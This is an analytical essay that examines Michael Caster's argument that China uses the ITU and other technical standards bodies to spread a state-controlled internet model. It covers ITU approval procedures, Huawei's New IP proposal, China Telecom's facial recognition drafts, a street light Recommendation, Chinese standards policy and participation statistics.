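# Michael Caster on Chinese influence in the ITU and other technical standards bodies

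## How technical standards are set, and why Caster says they affect human rights

Michael Caster is a human rights advocate who heads the Global China Programme at ARTICLE 19, a British free-expression organisation named after an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He has worked on China since 2009, when he and the Swedish activist Peter Dahlin founded China Action, a small Beijing group that trained and supported rights lawyers. According to Safeguard Defenders, its successor, which Caster co-founded, China Action closed in 2016 after a crackdown in which many of its staff and partners went to prison or disappeared. Caster later managed ARTICLE 19's digital programme in Asia (the post listed in his Tech Policy Press contributor profile, *Michael Caster*) and was in his current role by April 2025.

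Caster argues that the Chinese state and Chinese companies use technical standards bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), to spread a state-controlled model of the internet, and that this affects human rights far beyond China. He has said little about the ITU itself, mostly in Hendrix's *Understanding the Digital Silk Road* (2024), a podcast transcript, and Noubel's *How China's model of internet censorship is getting traction in Asia*, an email interview from April 2025. Caster doesn't explain in either one how a standards body works, and his argument is hard to judge without knowing that.

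### How the ITU makes a standard

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together or sets how a technology should perform. Wi-Fi, 5G and JPEG are standards. Compliance is usually voluntary, but a company that ignores the common standards will struggle to compete, as the UN human rights office (OHCHR) notes in *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023). States also sometimes make a standard compulsory or accept compliance with it as evidence of lawful behaviour.

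The ITU is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Its standardisation sector, ITU-T, issues standards called Recommendations. A member state, or a company that pays for membership, starts the process by submitting a written contribution to a study group, a committee of experts that drafts standards. The experts debate and revise the text, mostly in small meetings on a single technical "question". These meetings have no interpreters, so in practice they are held in English. When a study group meeting agrees that the draft is mature enough, it gives its "consent", which starts a timed approval process.

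The draft then usually goes through a fast route called the Alternative Approval Process, whose stages are listed in ITU's *About AAP*. The process starts with a Last Call, normally four weeks long, in which member states and companies with full sector membership may comment. Associates, a lesser class of member, may also comment at this stage, but the ITU gives them no other part in the approval. If nobody raises anything more serious than a typing error, the draft becomes an ITU Recommendation. Otherwise, the experts try to settle the comments, and a further review of about three weeks may follow. If disagreement remains, the draft goes back to the study group, which may approve it or fail to agree.

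A draft can also leave the fast route for a traditional process. The ITU (2006) revised the rules so that states could declare, even at the final study group meeting, that a draft had acquired policy or regulatory implications. The edition now in force, from the ITU (2024), did not change the fast route. OHCHR says ITU standards need consensus among member states, but on the fast route consensus can mean only that nobody objected in time, so a government that sends no experts and reads no drafts has in effect agreed.

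A Recommendation binds nobody until a state writes it into law or procurement rules, a point commentators often miss. Kristen Cordell considerably overstated the force of study group recommendations in *The International Telecommunication Union*, a 2020 commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, by writing that they may become legal standards binding on all member states. Regulators and multinational companies still adopt them widely, partly because of the ITU's reputation for impartiality, as the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital explained in *Three reasons human rights defenders should care about the ITU* (2022). One Recommendation, X.509, defines the format of the certificates behind secure web connections, so almost anyone who banks online relies on an ITU standard.

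### Who takes part, and who decides

Governments do not make the final decisions in most other standards bodies. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains the core protocols of the internet. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, produces the Wi-Fi standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) consist of national bodies, some public and some private. The comparison below is based on OHCHR's account and on *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023), a book chapter about how standards bodies choose their leaders.

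| Body | Who may take part | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| ITU | States; companies, universities and other organisations as paying members with fewer rights | States, which alone can vote, usually by consensus |
| IETF | Any individual; there is no formal membership | Working group chairs, who judge whether the group has reached consensus |
| IEEE | Individual professionals, often with an employer behind them | Working groups, each under its own rules for consensus and voting |
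| ISO and IEC | One national body per country, which nominates experts | The national bodies, with equal votes |

The ITU uses multilateral governance, in which governments decide among themselves. The IETF is much closer to multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers and civil society take part alongside governments. China promotes cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state may set the rules for the internet on its territory. A government with that view would understandably prefer the ITU, because it would want states to write the international rules as well. The ITU's 2022 election for secretary-general was partly about this choice between models. According to Global Partners Digital, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who won, stood for an open and inclusive model, while Rashid Ismailov stood for a top-down one with more control for governments.

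Standards bodies described as "open" may not be equally open to everyone in practice. The ITU has formal barriers. OHCHR reported that most companies pay a fee of 31,800 Swiss francs a year, and that a state can object to the membership of civil society groups on its territory. The IETF has no such rule, and the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which gives the IETF technical direction, told the UN that anyone can consult the record of its discussions. Yet in figures from 2021, 38.9 per cent of participants at IETF meetings came from the United States and 9.7 per cent from China, the next largest group. At the IEEE, fees and the resources needed to participate often leave industry over-represented, according to *Human rights in standards development organizations and other relevant organizations* (2025), a comparative study by the ITU secretariat. The Center for Democracy and Technology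 (CDT, 2023) describes civil society as "a small but important minority" across all these bodies.

### From a design choice to a person's rights

Suppose a standard required every device to carry a permanent identifier, store it in a ledger that nobody can alter, and present it whenever the device connects. An engineer could defend this on security grounds, since it would make devices harder to impersonate. But it would also reduce owners' privacy considerably, because a network operator could link everything a phone does over its lifetime. Owners who knew this might hesitate to read or post about forbidden subjects, which would limit their free expression. The operator could also see which phones keep contacting the same organiser, which would affect freedom of association. An official who objected to any of this activity could have that one phone cut off. A government would still have to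 choose to use the identifier in these ways, but it would not have to build a separate system to do so.

The example is partly hypothetical, but OHCHR listed permanent device identifiers of this kind among recent internet proposals that would enable pervasive tracking and censorship. It did not say who had proposed them.

Design choices can also protect people, sometimes by correcting earlier choices. The original web protocol, HTTP, did not encrypt traffic, which OHCHR says helped make mass surveillance programmes possible. Most web services have since moved to an encrypted version. In 2015 the IETF introduced an error code, 451, that tells visitors a page is unavailable for legal reasons, which at least makes the blocking visible. The same standard can both help and harm people. The domain name system, for example, lets people reach a website by its name, but it is also one of the main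 points where a government can block the site.

### Caster's argument

The steps below come from the 2024 conversation with Hendrix, where Caster set them out less tidily:

1. Many countries need internet infrastructure, and China is a leading supplier of it. Caster grants that the need is real and that the Chinese offer is popular.
2. The equipment comes with advice on how to govern it. Agreements under the Digital Silk Road (an umbrella name for the digital side of China's Belt and Road Initiative) bring policy exchanges and memoranda of understanding, and a government with new networks needs new laws for them anyway.
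3. The model on offer is state-controlled and opaque, with the Great Firewall, China's national censorship system, as its fullest expression.
4. As more countries sign such agreements, Chinese technologies, and the norms or standards attached to them, slowly become normal.
5. China can then present them more easily in international bodies as norms that already exist.
6. In those bodies, Chinese language on security and sovereignty steers texts away from universal human rights and from the open, multistakeholder internet.

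In the interview with Noubel, Caster applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. He said China signs cooperation agreements on AI tools while promoting its own "best practice" in governing them, and that wider adoption follows. He also said China had tried a few years earlier to push its own facial recognition standards at the ITU.

All of these steps could happen without a plan to remake the internet. Steps 1 to 5 would work in much the same way if Huawei only wanted to sell equipment. Caster does believe there is such a plan, and he said in an ARTICLE 19 newsletter that China ultimately aims to supplant the principles of internet freedom. Catherine Tai of the Center for International Private Enterprise, the other guest in the 2024 conversation, left the question open, asking whether China offers cheap infrastructure to unload industrial capacity, to export a governance model,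 or both.

Caster's argument is weakest between steps 4 and 5. His examples for the early steps are mostly laws and decrees, such as Cambodia's 2021 order for a national internet gateway through which all traffic would pass. These are not technical standards, and he does not name a standard in either interview that spread through bilateral deals and was then accepted at the ITU. His evidence from inside the ITU consists of Chinese appointments to committees and working groups, activity on AI and facial recognition, and a remark that China "nearly" took the chairmanship at the last election. That remark is mistaken, since the candidates for secretary-general in 2022 were an American and a Russian. Zhao Houlin, a Chinese official, had won the post in 2014 and 2018 and could not run a third time.

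The more common argument about China and the ITU is the reverse, that the ITU first approves a standard and poorer countries then adopt it as policy. Global Partners Digital warned in 2022 that developing countries tend to adopt ITU standards verbatim. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* likewise reports that governments in Africa and Asia adopt ITU standards as regulatory policy, and suggests that Chinese companies use the ITU to promote their technologies outside the West.

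Both could be true, each reinforcing the other, but they call for different evidence. If influence starts at the ITU, a proposal that the ITU rejects does little harm, and one that it approves matters only if governments adopt it. In Caster's version, a rejection matters less, because the bilateral deals continue and the next proposal may get more votes. His account can therefore survive a failed proposal, but this also makes it harder to refute. The strongest support for it would be a case in which countries bought Chinese systems and then backed the matching proposal at the ITU. The closest thing to such a case comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that is critical of the whole debate. Its *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* reported that China had used technology projects in Africa to gather support there for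 New IP, a proposal by Huawei and Chinese partners for a new set of internet protocols.

### Whether standards are the right target

ITIF nevertheless told the UN that "standards are not central to the issue". It argued that governments impose their values on technology through laws, and that people who worry about human rights should take the matter up with legislators. It also argued that standards are voluntary. If the ITU had approved a facial recognition standard built for ethnic profiling, the United States or the United Kingdom could have declined to use it, and companies would have had little reason to build to a specification that major markets refuse. ITIF gave the example of a standard the ITU approved in 2012 for deep packet inspection, a technique for examining the contents of internet traffic. The standard has an option for inspecting encrypted traffic, and ITIF found it unclear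 who uses the standard.

ITIF regarded the ITU as a problem because governments make the decisions there. It feared that human rights advocates, alarmed by a few bad proposals in one place, would invite governments into standards bodies that work well without them.

The best reply comes from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), in a submission to the same UN inquiry. APC conceded that standards do not fully determine how people use or abuse a technology, but held that they are critical to what is possible. A law ordering the tracking of every phone cannot be enforced if the network cannot track phones. Refusal is also an option mainly for countries with large markets and well-staffed regulators. A small state that buys a complete network from one supplier will probably accept whatever capabilities the supplier includes.

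ITIF's objection is weaker against Caster in particular than it first seems, because his early steps are already largely about laws. It does apply to the last two. Once a government has bought the equipment and passed the decree, ITU approval probably adds legitimacy and some protection in trade disputes, which are useful but matter much less than the power to make law. World Trade Organization rules favour international standards as a way of avoiding trade barriers, and OHCHR notes that the WTO in effect recognises only ISO, the IEC and the ITU as international standard-setters. A state can therefore defend requiring equipment built to an ITU Recommendation more easily than requiring equipment built to a Chinese national standard.

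### What the UN human rights office concluded

OHCHR's 2023 report was closer to APC's position than to ITIF's. It accepted that human rights can't simply be hard-coded into a standard, but found that standards can enable violations and that rights considerations often play only a minor role in drafting them. It called on states not to develop standards that could foreseeably facilitate abuses, and to include human rights experts in their delegations. It also said that standards bodies should assess a standard's likely effects on rights before adopting it and monitor them afterwards, and that the ITU should reconsider the rule that lets states object to civil society groups.

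Caster can cite this as support for his general claim that standards affect human rights, but it is weaker support for his argument about China. OHCHR did not single out China, and its criticism of unequal power was that standard-setting benefits large companies and the governments of high-income countries.

The report cites no submission from ARTICLE 19. Some years earlier, in a submission to a UN special rapporteur's separate study of telecommunications and internet access companies, the organisation had discussed the role of standards bodies, including the ITU, in protecting free expression (ARTICLE 19, 2016).

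The 2023 report has had some effect inside the ITU. The Czech Republic put it before the ITU Council that year. The Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Joint Statement on Technical Standards and Human Rights in Digital Technologies* (2024) urged everyone involved in standards to consider the report, and a follow-up study, OHCHR's *Making technical standards work for humanity* (2025), turned its findings into more practical advice. By July 2026 an ITU-T advisory group was discussing draft human rights guidelines, according to OHCHR's *Technical standards and human rights* (2026), a presentation to researchers at an IETF meeting. The draft guidelines have 15 screening questions, with checks before work on a standard starts, after it is drafted and before it is adopted. They may meet resistance. A 2025 study by the ITU secretariat found that some participants in standards bodies regard human rights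 language as "too political".

### The charge that internet freedom is a Western cause

Justin Hendrix asked Caster whether people in the region see talk of internet freedom as code for American or Western influence, or see a double standard in it. Caster answered that repressive states make this argument, and that people in Asia, like people anywhere else, do not want to be detained for what they post. He pointed out that a Chinese diplomat, P.C. Chang, helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and that South Korea had just joined the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that supports rights online.

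That is a good answer on whether the rights are universal, but it doesn't address the double standard, which Caster had given evidence of earlier in the same conversation. He said China relied heavily on an American company, Cisco, to build the Great Firewall. He also said a senior official at a democratic country's embassy had once told him, almost with pride, that they were promoting a company from their own country to help with Cambodia's gateway, because at least it would not be China.

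The charge can also be about institutions more than values. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* says that Chinese and other non-Western participants see industry-led bodies such as the IETF and IEEE as biased towards Western interests and lacking diversity in their leadership. Someone who believes in free expression can still question why a body that draws nearly four in ten of its participants from one country should write protocols for the whole world. Caster's remedy is wider participation. His model is Taiwan, where programmers, lawyers and members of parliament work on digital policy together. Tai supports the same approach but described a limit to it. At a UN Internet Governance Forum some years earlier, she had found civil society from China and Russia essentially absent. She explained that a genuine Chinese civil society group would not be able to attend.

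## What the disputed proposals said: New IP and facial recognition

Critics of China's role at the ITU usually cite two initiatives, New IP (Huawei's plan for new internet protocols) and a draft standard for facial recognition in surveillance cameras. Neither became an ITU Recommendation. In his two interviews, Caster cites the facial recognition work but never mentions New IP. The case against New IP therefore comes from other sources, mainly *Technical Standards and Human Rights* (2022), a chapter by Emily Taylor and colleagues for Chatham House, a London think tank.

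### How the internet carries data, and what Huawei wanted to change

A computer that sends an email or a video cuts it into packets and puts a header with the destination address on each one. Each router along the way reads the address, queues the packet behind those that arrived earlier, and sends it on to the next router. When the queue gets too long, the router drops packets. Engineers call this "best effort" delivery because the network does not guarantee when, or whether, a packet will arrive.

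Email copes well with late packets, but Huawei argued that remote surgery and factory machines controlled over the internet would not. In a factory, a late packet could spoil a product or break equipment.

Engineers had worked on the problem for decades. In 1994 the IETF produced a scheme that let an application reserve capacity on every router along its path, but routers had too much to keep track of. A simpler scheme from 1998 sorted traffic into priority classes, which made prompt delivery more likely but didn't guarantee it. Neither spread across the whole internet. According to Mueller and Yoo (2023) in *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda*, the main obstacle may have been commercial, because rival operators would have had to agree on prices and show one another how their networks ran.

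Mueller and Yoo, of the University of Pennsylvania's law school, reconstructed Huawei's plan from internal ITU documents and the company's own research. They found that Huawei never submitted anything close to a finished standard. In September 2019 it asked the ITU to start planning future protocols and sketched what they might do. Each packet would carry a "contract," placed between its header and its content, specifying how quickly and reliably routers should deliver it. Addresses in IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, are always 128 bits long, which Huawei considered wasteful for small sensors. It wanted addresses of varying length that could also stand for a piece of content, a person or a geographic position.

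The controversial part was "intrinsic security", which Huawei described in more detail in March 2020. Attackers who flood a target with traffic to knock it offline sometimes forge the source addresses of their packets. Under Huawei's design, a router in the sender's network would check that the source address was genuine and add a cryptographic code to the packet. Routers in the receiving network would discard any packet whose code failed verification. If an abnormal volume of traffic with genuine addresses still got through, the receiving network could send an "accountability agent" in the sender's network a request to cut the sender off. Each packet would also carry an encrypted value, derived partly from an identifier linked to the subscriber's real identity. With the operator's help, investigators could trace illegal traffic to a person.

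### What the documents contained and what critics inferred

The Financial Times brought New IP to public attention in March 2020, with reports of tracking features and a "shut up command". The Chatham House chapter later made the fullest human rights case against it. Taylor and colleagues argued that governments would no longer need to hack or interfere with a network to monitor people, because monitoring would be built into the network itself. They also warned of "microtargeted shutdowns", in which a government disconnects particular protesters without the unpopularity of switching off the internet for everyone.

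| What critics feared | What Huawei's documents contained | What critics inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Packets that identify the user | An encrypted value linked to the subscriber, which only the network operator could decode and which changed with each flow of data | Permanent profiles of what each person reads and does |
| A remote off switch | A request from the receiving network to the sender's network, meant to stop floods of traffic | Disconnection of dissidents |
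| Addresses that reveal people or content | A format with room for such addresses, but no design for them | Networks that read and block forbidden material |
| A blockchain log | A shared ledger for domain names and addresses, which Huawei developed as a separate proposal | A traceable record of every user's activity |

The texts firmly support the first two fears. Only the operator could decode the identity, but many governments can order an operator to do so. The documents also left open whether the sender's network could refuse a request to cut somebody off. Mueller and Yoo, who are sceptical of most of the alarm, call the shut-off feature "ripe for abuse". They add that tracing packets to subscribers would do little against serious attackers, who mostly work through innocent people's hijacked computers.

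The other two fears are more speculative. Even if an address format could name a person or an article, nobody would have to use it that way, and the effect on privacy would depend on designs that did not yet exist. Chatham House describes the blockchain as a layer of New IP that would track domain name lookups, which could expose what people read. But the ledger in the separate draft that Mueller and Yoo examined would have recorded events such as the transfer of a domain name or the assignment of a block of addresses, so it would have been more a record of who held names and addresses than of what people read.

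### Whether New IP was meant for censorship

Mueller and Yoo find it "equally plausible" that Huawei's motives were economic. China already controls its internet well with the existing protocols. It licenses internet providers, keeps the connections to the outside world in state hands, makes companies liable for what users post, and requires real-name registration. Researchers at Tsinghua University had developed a source-checking system similar to New IP's more than a decade earlier, and a Chinese IPv6 network was already running a version of it. In 2021 Huawei's researchers published nearly the same security design as New IP's, but for IPv6. The Chinese government therefore did not need New IP to get these features. Faster and more reliable industrial networks, however, are a stated aim of Chinese industrial policy, and Huawei would have sold the equipment.

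Chatham House partly answers this. It cites research that China's surveillance programmes are poorly digitised and poorly integrated, and it argues that New IP would have connected them. I think many readers of Caster would say that a better answer concerns other countries.

Mueller and Yoo ask what China would gain at home, while Caster writes about governments that lack China's licensing system and obedient platforms. Those governments would gain much more than China would from a network with built-in identity checks.

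Mueller and Yoo, like ITIF, reply that ITU standards are voluntary. The ITU's standards arm backed two earlier rivals to today's internet protocols, X.25 in the 1970s and the OSI suite in the 1980s, and both lost in the market. This argument is persuasive for the global internet, but less so for small states that depend on one supplier.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, had attacked the press coverage within days. It said the supposed standard was a white paper proposing a new research group, with no technical specifications for judging whether the result would be authoritarian. It argued that replacing the Internet Protocol would take decades, since IPv6 had still not displaced its predecessor after 20 years. It also pointed out that the Financial Times had drawn on a paper for NATO by Taylor's consultancy, Oxford Information Labs. The newspaper's reports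 and the Chatham House chapter are therefore not fully independent.

The group was right about the missing specifications but too quick to dismiss the shut-off command. It ridiculed the idea of a central button that all governments would have to share. Huawei's security contribution of the same month included a way for one network to request that another cut off a user, without any central button.

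On the whole, the documents support Mueller and Yoo better. One part of the broad, unfinished plan poses a real risk to anonymity, and most of the rest concerns performance. Chatham House writes about what New IP "would" do to rights, which is too confident for something nobody had designed. But the documents cannot establish motive, and Mueller and Yoo do not say that they do.

### How New IP ended, and what followed it

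Huawei's Richard Li had presented the vision behind New IP in July 2018, under the name Network 2030. After the criticism of 2020, Li wrote that New IP would complement the existing protocol by connecting industrial networks to the internet. In July 2020 Huawei renamed the work Future Vertical Communications Networks. The renamed proposal kept nearly all the features but limited them to industries such as manufacturing and energy. Huawei may have been retreating under bad publicity, or it may have decided that it really wanted industrial customers. In December 2020 an ITU study group still declined to approve the study questions Huawei had proposed, and its report recorded a "significant number of objections".

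The blockchain proposal got further. Its draft, Y.2086, reached the Last Call stage in late 2021 and would have passed if British delegates had not raised substantive objections. Passing it would have given ITU approval to an alternative to the system run by ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names and internet addresses. In early 2023 the draft still faced another review, and Mueller and Yoo expected it to struggle.

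By then the most likely successor to New IP was IPv6+, a Chinese label for a collection of technologies that work with the existing protocol. Some commentators call it New IP under another name. Mueller and Yoo disagree, because IPv6+ is not a new protocol and engineers at bodies such as the IETF were already developing its components. ITIF had argued that authoritarian governments bring troubling proposals to the ITU because those proposals would fail in more open bodies. That may be true of the security features, but a 2021 notice from two Chinese regulators called for more Chinese participation in the IETF's work on IPv6.

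These outcomes fit poorly with the last steps of Caster's argument. Support from more governments would not have saved New IP, since one or two objecting states can usually stop a technical draft at the ITU. The ITU's standardisation assembly can vote by simple majority, but it rarely does, and such votes nearly always concern economic or policy matters. China would need the objectors to stop paying attention, and Y.2086 came close to passing with only the British objecting.

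### The facial recognition drafts

In September 2017 China Telecom, a state-owned operator, submitted a *proposed new work item on requirements for face recognition systems* to the ITU. Two months later the ITU registered a draft titled *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems*, probably from the same project. The editor posted an updated draft in October 2019. That December the Financial Times reported on leaked drafts for facial recognition and video monitoring, and named China Telecom, the equipment maker ZTE and the camera maker Dahua among the proposers.

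According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*, the facial recognition draft required systems to store people's features, including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars, in a database. It suggested that police could use the technology to examine people in public places and that employers could use it to check attendance. It also suggested comparing a national "fugitive library" with a "local population library" to find criminals in hiding.

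Human rights lawyers objected, with good reason, that this was policy in the form of a technical specification. Cameras from different makers need a common file format to work together, as Axios noted in *China's move on face-recognition standards*, but not a list of reasons for the police to search a crowd. The race field also had parallels in China. *Geopolitical implications of AI and digital surveillance adoption* (Peterson and Hoffman, 2022) reports that China's Ministry of Public Security issued facial recognition guidelines in December 2017 that called for detecting Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and that other Chinese standards covered ethnicity and skin colour. This supports Caster's argument better than anything in New IP, because the proposers were asking the ITU to endorse a practice that Chinese police already used against a minority.

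Mehwish Ansari, a colleague of Caster's at ARTICLE 19, said such a draft could get so far because ITU standards meetings had "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts present", according to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*. Ansari also thought the technology was too immature for anyone to set standards for it.

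The draft was due by the end of 2019 and was then to take the fast approval route, but in March 2020 the ITU moved it to the traditional process, which is for drafts with policy or regulatory implications. In April 2021, 19 European states and the European Union proposed discontinuing the work item, and the study group agreed that month. The ITU restricts the text of the proposal to members, so the Europeans' detailed reasons are not public. *Corporations and the making of public standards in international law*, a chapter on Chinese companies at the ITU, gives data protection as an official reason for the wider Western resistance.

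Caster's 2025 statement that China had "tried" to push its facial recognition standards at the ITU therefore fits the record. Peterson and Hoffman went further, writing in June 2022 that African, Asian and Middle Eastern countries had widely adopted China's ITU facial recognition standards. That claim is hard to reconcile with the ITU's decision to abandon the draft 14 months earlier. They may have been thinking of 2019 press reports that countries in those regions often adopt ITU standards in general.

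### A street light standard that passed

Another Chinese proposal passed with much less trouble. A draft on *Requirements and functional architecture of smart street light service* entered the ITU's work programme in March 2017. Its supporters were China Mobile, ZTE, the equipment maker Fiberhome, China's industry ministry, the Russian research institute NIIR, and Egypt. Its two editors worked for China Mobile and ZTE. The study group consented to the draft on 13 December 2018, and it received final approval on 6 June 2019, according to the ITU's approval record. It became Recommendation Y.4458, which the ITU's publications page lists as in force.

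Y.4458 sets out what a networked street lighting service must be able to do and how its parts fit together. According to the ITU's summary, it aims to save energy, make maintenance easier and improve city services, and an appendix gives examples of use. Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019) reported that the standard reflects the design of ZTE's own street light, including an option to add video monitoring. An optional camera on a street light is far less intrusive than a database of skin colour, but ZTE did gain an international standard that resembled its product. Mueller and Yoo suspected that New IP was motivated by the same kind of commercial advantage.

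Egypt's support slightly favours Caster's argument, but to use it as the kind of example he needs, Caster would need evidence that Egypt had bought Chinese systems before giving that support.

### Surveillance and AI at the ITU since 2021

The ITU's work on AI surveillance continued after the facial recognition draft ended. The expert group responsible covered *Intelligent visual systems and services*, the ITU's term for systems that let a computer inspect and identify images, and already oversaw 14 major Recommendations. The group's terms of reference list privacy among the subjects to study but do not mention human rights. On 5 April 2021, a day before the Europeans asked the group to drop facial recognition, China Telecom and a Beijing university proposed a new work item on security requirements for video surveillance.

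In December 2022 the ITU approved Recommendation F.743.19 for "intelligent" surveillance cameras. It grades cameras on functions such as detecting a target, extracting its features and identifying behaviour, according to the ITU (2022). The summary does not mention faces, but a system for tracking people would depend on these functions. In October 2022 the study group had chosen a faster approval process for the draft, so it did not go through the slower review that the facial recognition draft received.

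A related draft on *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* was still open in September 2024, when the ITU carried it into its next four-year study period. Two of its three editors had also edited the facial recognition draft. The vehicle draft was also on the fast route, although a system that recognises vehicles can reveal where their owners go.

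Critics disagree about what to do. Peterson and Hoffman want the United States and its allies to propose their own facial recognition standards at the ITU and to subsidise companies that help write them. That would give buyers an alternative, but also bring more surveillance companies into meetings where Ansari found almost nobody representing the people being filmed. Peterson and Hoffman also urge civil society groups to take part, which would address Ansari's complaint more directly. The human rights guidelines that an ITU advisory group was discussing in July 2026 could also help if study groups apply them to drafts on the fast route.

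## What Chinese policy documents and participation records show

The disputed drafts don't establish motive, because a company might want the same standard for profit that a government wants for control. Chinese policy documents are better evidence of intent, but they can't show influence, since a government may announce that it will lead the world in standards and then fail to do so. The evidence of influence is in membership lists, votes and elections.

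### Where China Standards 2035 came from

China Standards 2035 began in 2018 as a research project by the Chinese Academy of Engineering and China's standards regulators to advise the government on long-term strategy, though people often describe it as a published master plan. The official policy came in October 2021, when the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the National Standardisation Development Outline. Outsiders now tend to treat the project and the Outline as the same thing. ITIF's *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape* (2021), for instance, cites the Outline as its source on China Standards 2035.

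Many of the Outline's goals are routine. By 2025 the government wanted to write a national standard in under 18 months on average, leave more of the writing to companies and industry associations, and convert at least 85 per cent of international standards into Chinese ones. The last goal would be odd if China meant to replace the international system. But the government also wanted more influence abroad. The standards plan, in the translation that ITIF quotes, commits China to cooperation on standards with Belt and Road countries and to closer dialogue within the BRICS group. ITIF adds that the plan includes larger subsidies and prizes for taking part in standards work.

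The report on the Digital Silk Road that Caster helped to write (ARTICLE 19, 2024) dates China Standards 2035 too early. According to the report, a 2015 white paper from China's planning agency stressed the country's ambition to lead in standards "under the China Standards 2035 policy", but the research project of that name didn't start until 2018. ARTICLE 19 probably attached the later name to an older ambition.

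The mistake matters a little because it suggests that the standards strategy was part of the Digital Silk Road from the beginning. The correct dates show that China had been selling networks and signing standards agreements abroad for years before it had an overall standards strategy. Caster was more careful in his conversation with Hendrix, saying that the 2015 paper dealt at first with cables, satellites and backbone networks, and that the Digital Silk Road had evolved since.

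China's political aims are much plainer in its documents on internet governance. In a 2010 white paper, the government wrote that the United Nations "should be given full scope in international Internet administration". A 2022 white paper defends each country's right to choose its own model of governing the internet. Caster therefore doesn't have to infer that Beijing wants governments in charge, because Beijing has said so publicly for more than 15 years. The 2022 paper doesn't establish whether Beijing also wants other governments to censor.

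Chinese policy on AI standards follows the same preference for formal international bodies. In October 2023 China launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which ARTICLE 19 describes as firmly rooted in digital sovereignty. The action plan that followed in July 2025 calls for faster work on technical standards for AI safety, industry and ethics through the ITU, ISO and IEC. These are also the three bodies the WTO in effect recognises, so the choice has a trade explanation too. The ITU's members have since made AI standards for security and interoperability a priority for the next four years, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

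### Whether the companies act for the Party

Huawei and China Telecom submitted the best-known disputed proposals, so the government's intentions matter only as far as companies share or obey them. ARTICLE 19 argues that companies have little choice but to obey. Chinese company law obliges firms to provide the "necessary conditions" for Party organisations, which are groups of Communist Party members inside the firm. By 2018 nearly 93 per cent of China's top 500 companies had one. In 2020 the Party's leadership called on private businesses to "unswervingly follow the Party" and take an active part in the Belt and Road. Huawei executive Zhou Daiqi was also the company's Party secretary, and ARTICLE 19 says he represented Huawei more often as Party secretary than as an executive, especially at high-level talks and when signing cooperation agreements.

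ARTICLE 19 also relies on Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law, under which "all organizations and citizens shall support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts". The organization holds that this duty covers Chinese technology companies working abroad. Catherine Tai told Hendrix that, according to friends in China, people in state-owned companies had long understood this as a tacit rule, and that the law only made it explicit.

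Huawei, ZTE and Alibaba say that they are independent and pose no risk of colluding with the government to gather intelligence or promote censorship technology. ARTICLE 19 calls these "empty assurances". It has the better argument on intelligence, since a company can't credibly promise to refuse what the law requires. But because Article 7 is about intelligence work, it is a reason to worry about who can read the data on a Chinese-built network and very little evidence of who decides what Huawei proposes at the ITU.

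A Party committee could decide what a company proposes, but the committee's existence is weak evidence that it does. If nearly every large Chinese company has one, its presence can't explain why one company proposes a new internet protocol and another proposes a street light. Party committees aren't needed to explain the facial recognition drafts, because the state owns China Telecom.

There is also a commercial explanation. A company that gets its patented invention into a standard can collect royalties from everyone who builds to it. ITIF reports that Qualcomm, an American chip designer, could earn up to $16.25 on each 5G phone, and that Huawei expected $2.50. ITIF also argues that a company with a large share of the equipment market will naturally have the most money for research and so the most to propose.

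Profit does not explain every vote by a Chinese company. ITIF describes a vote at 3GPP, the industry body that writes the specifications for mobile networks, on how 5G should correct transmission errors. The Chinese computer maker Lenovo had earlier voted for a method led by Qualcomm, but switched to one led by Huawei. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, later wrote that Chinese companies "should be united". ITIF takes this to mean that Lenovo would do whatever the government wanted, but patriotism or fear of an angry public would explain his words just as well. The motive hardly matters to the engineers on the losing side, because in each case Lenovo changed its vote for reasons other than technical merit. ITIF found such conflicts relatively rare at 3GPP and says this one badly damaged Huawei's reputation.

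### What the counts of participation measure

American politicians had been warning that China was coming to dominate standards bodies. ITIF tested this claim using counts from the ITU and 3GPP, but not from ISO or the IEC. The figures are from 2019 to 2021, so they describe the years of New IP and the facial recognition drafts better than the present.

| Measure | China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
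| Organisations registered as ITU members or associates | Fewer than the United States | United States: over 40 per cent more |
| Leadership posts in ITU-T study groups | Slightly more than the United States | United States: slightly fewer |
| 3GPP members, by the regional body they joined through | 128 through China's | 57 through North America's |
| Posts in 3GPP's system architecture groups since 2011 | 11 chairs, 26 vice-chairs | North America: 5 chairs, 50 vice-chairs |
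| 5G contributions to 3GPP, 2019 data | Huawei: 19,473, with 30 per cent approved | Ericsson: 15,072, with 34 per cent approved |

ITIF concluded that the numbers gave no "reason to panic". Some of them are weaker evidence than they look. The ITU figures count registered organisations, even if they don't attend meetings. The 3GPP membership gap shrinks when companies are counted by home country, because 40 American companies joined through Europe's regional body, compared with only 10 Chinese companies.

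A count of proposals is an especially poor measure of influence. Some tallies treat any edit to a draft as a contribution, so a company can raise its total by submitting many small changes. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, lists awards for contributions and inflated contribution numbers among its concerns about China. Approval rates correct for some of this. At the rates in the table, Huawei still had more contributions approved than Ericsson, roughly 5,800 to 5,100, but an approved contribution may be anything from a core method to a minor wording change. A count of proposals also leaves out the power to block. British delegates delayed the blockchain draft Y.2086 by objecting to it, and those objections would not appear in a count of British proposals.

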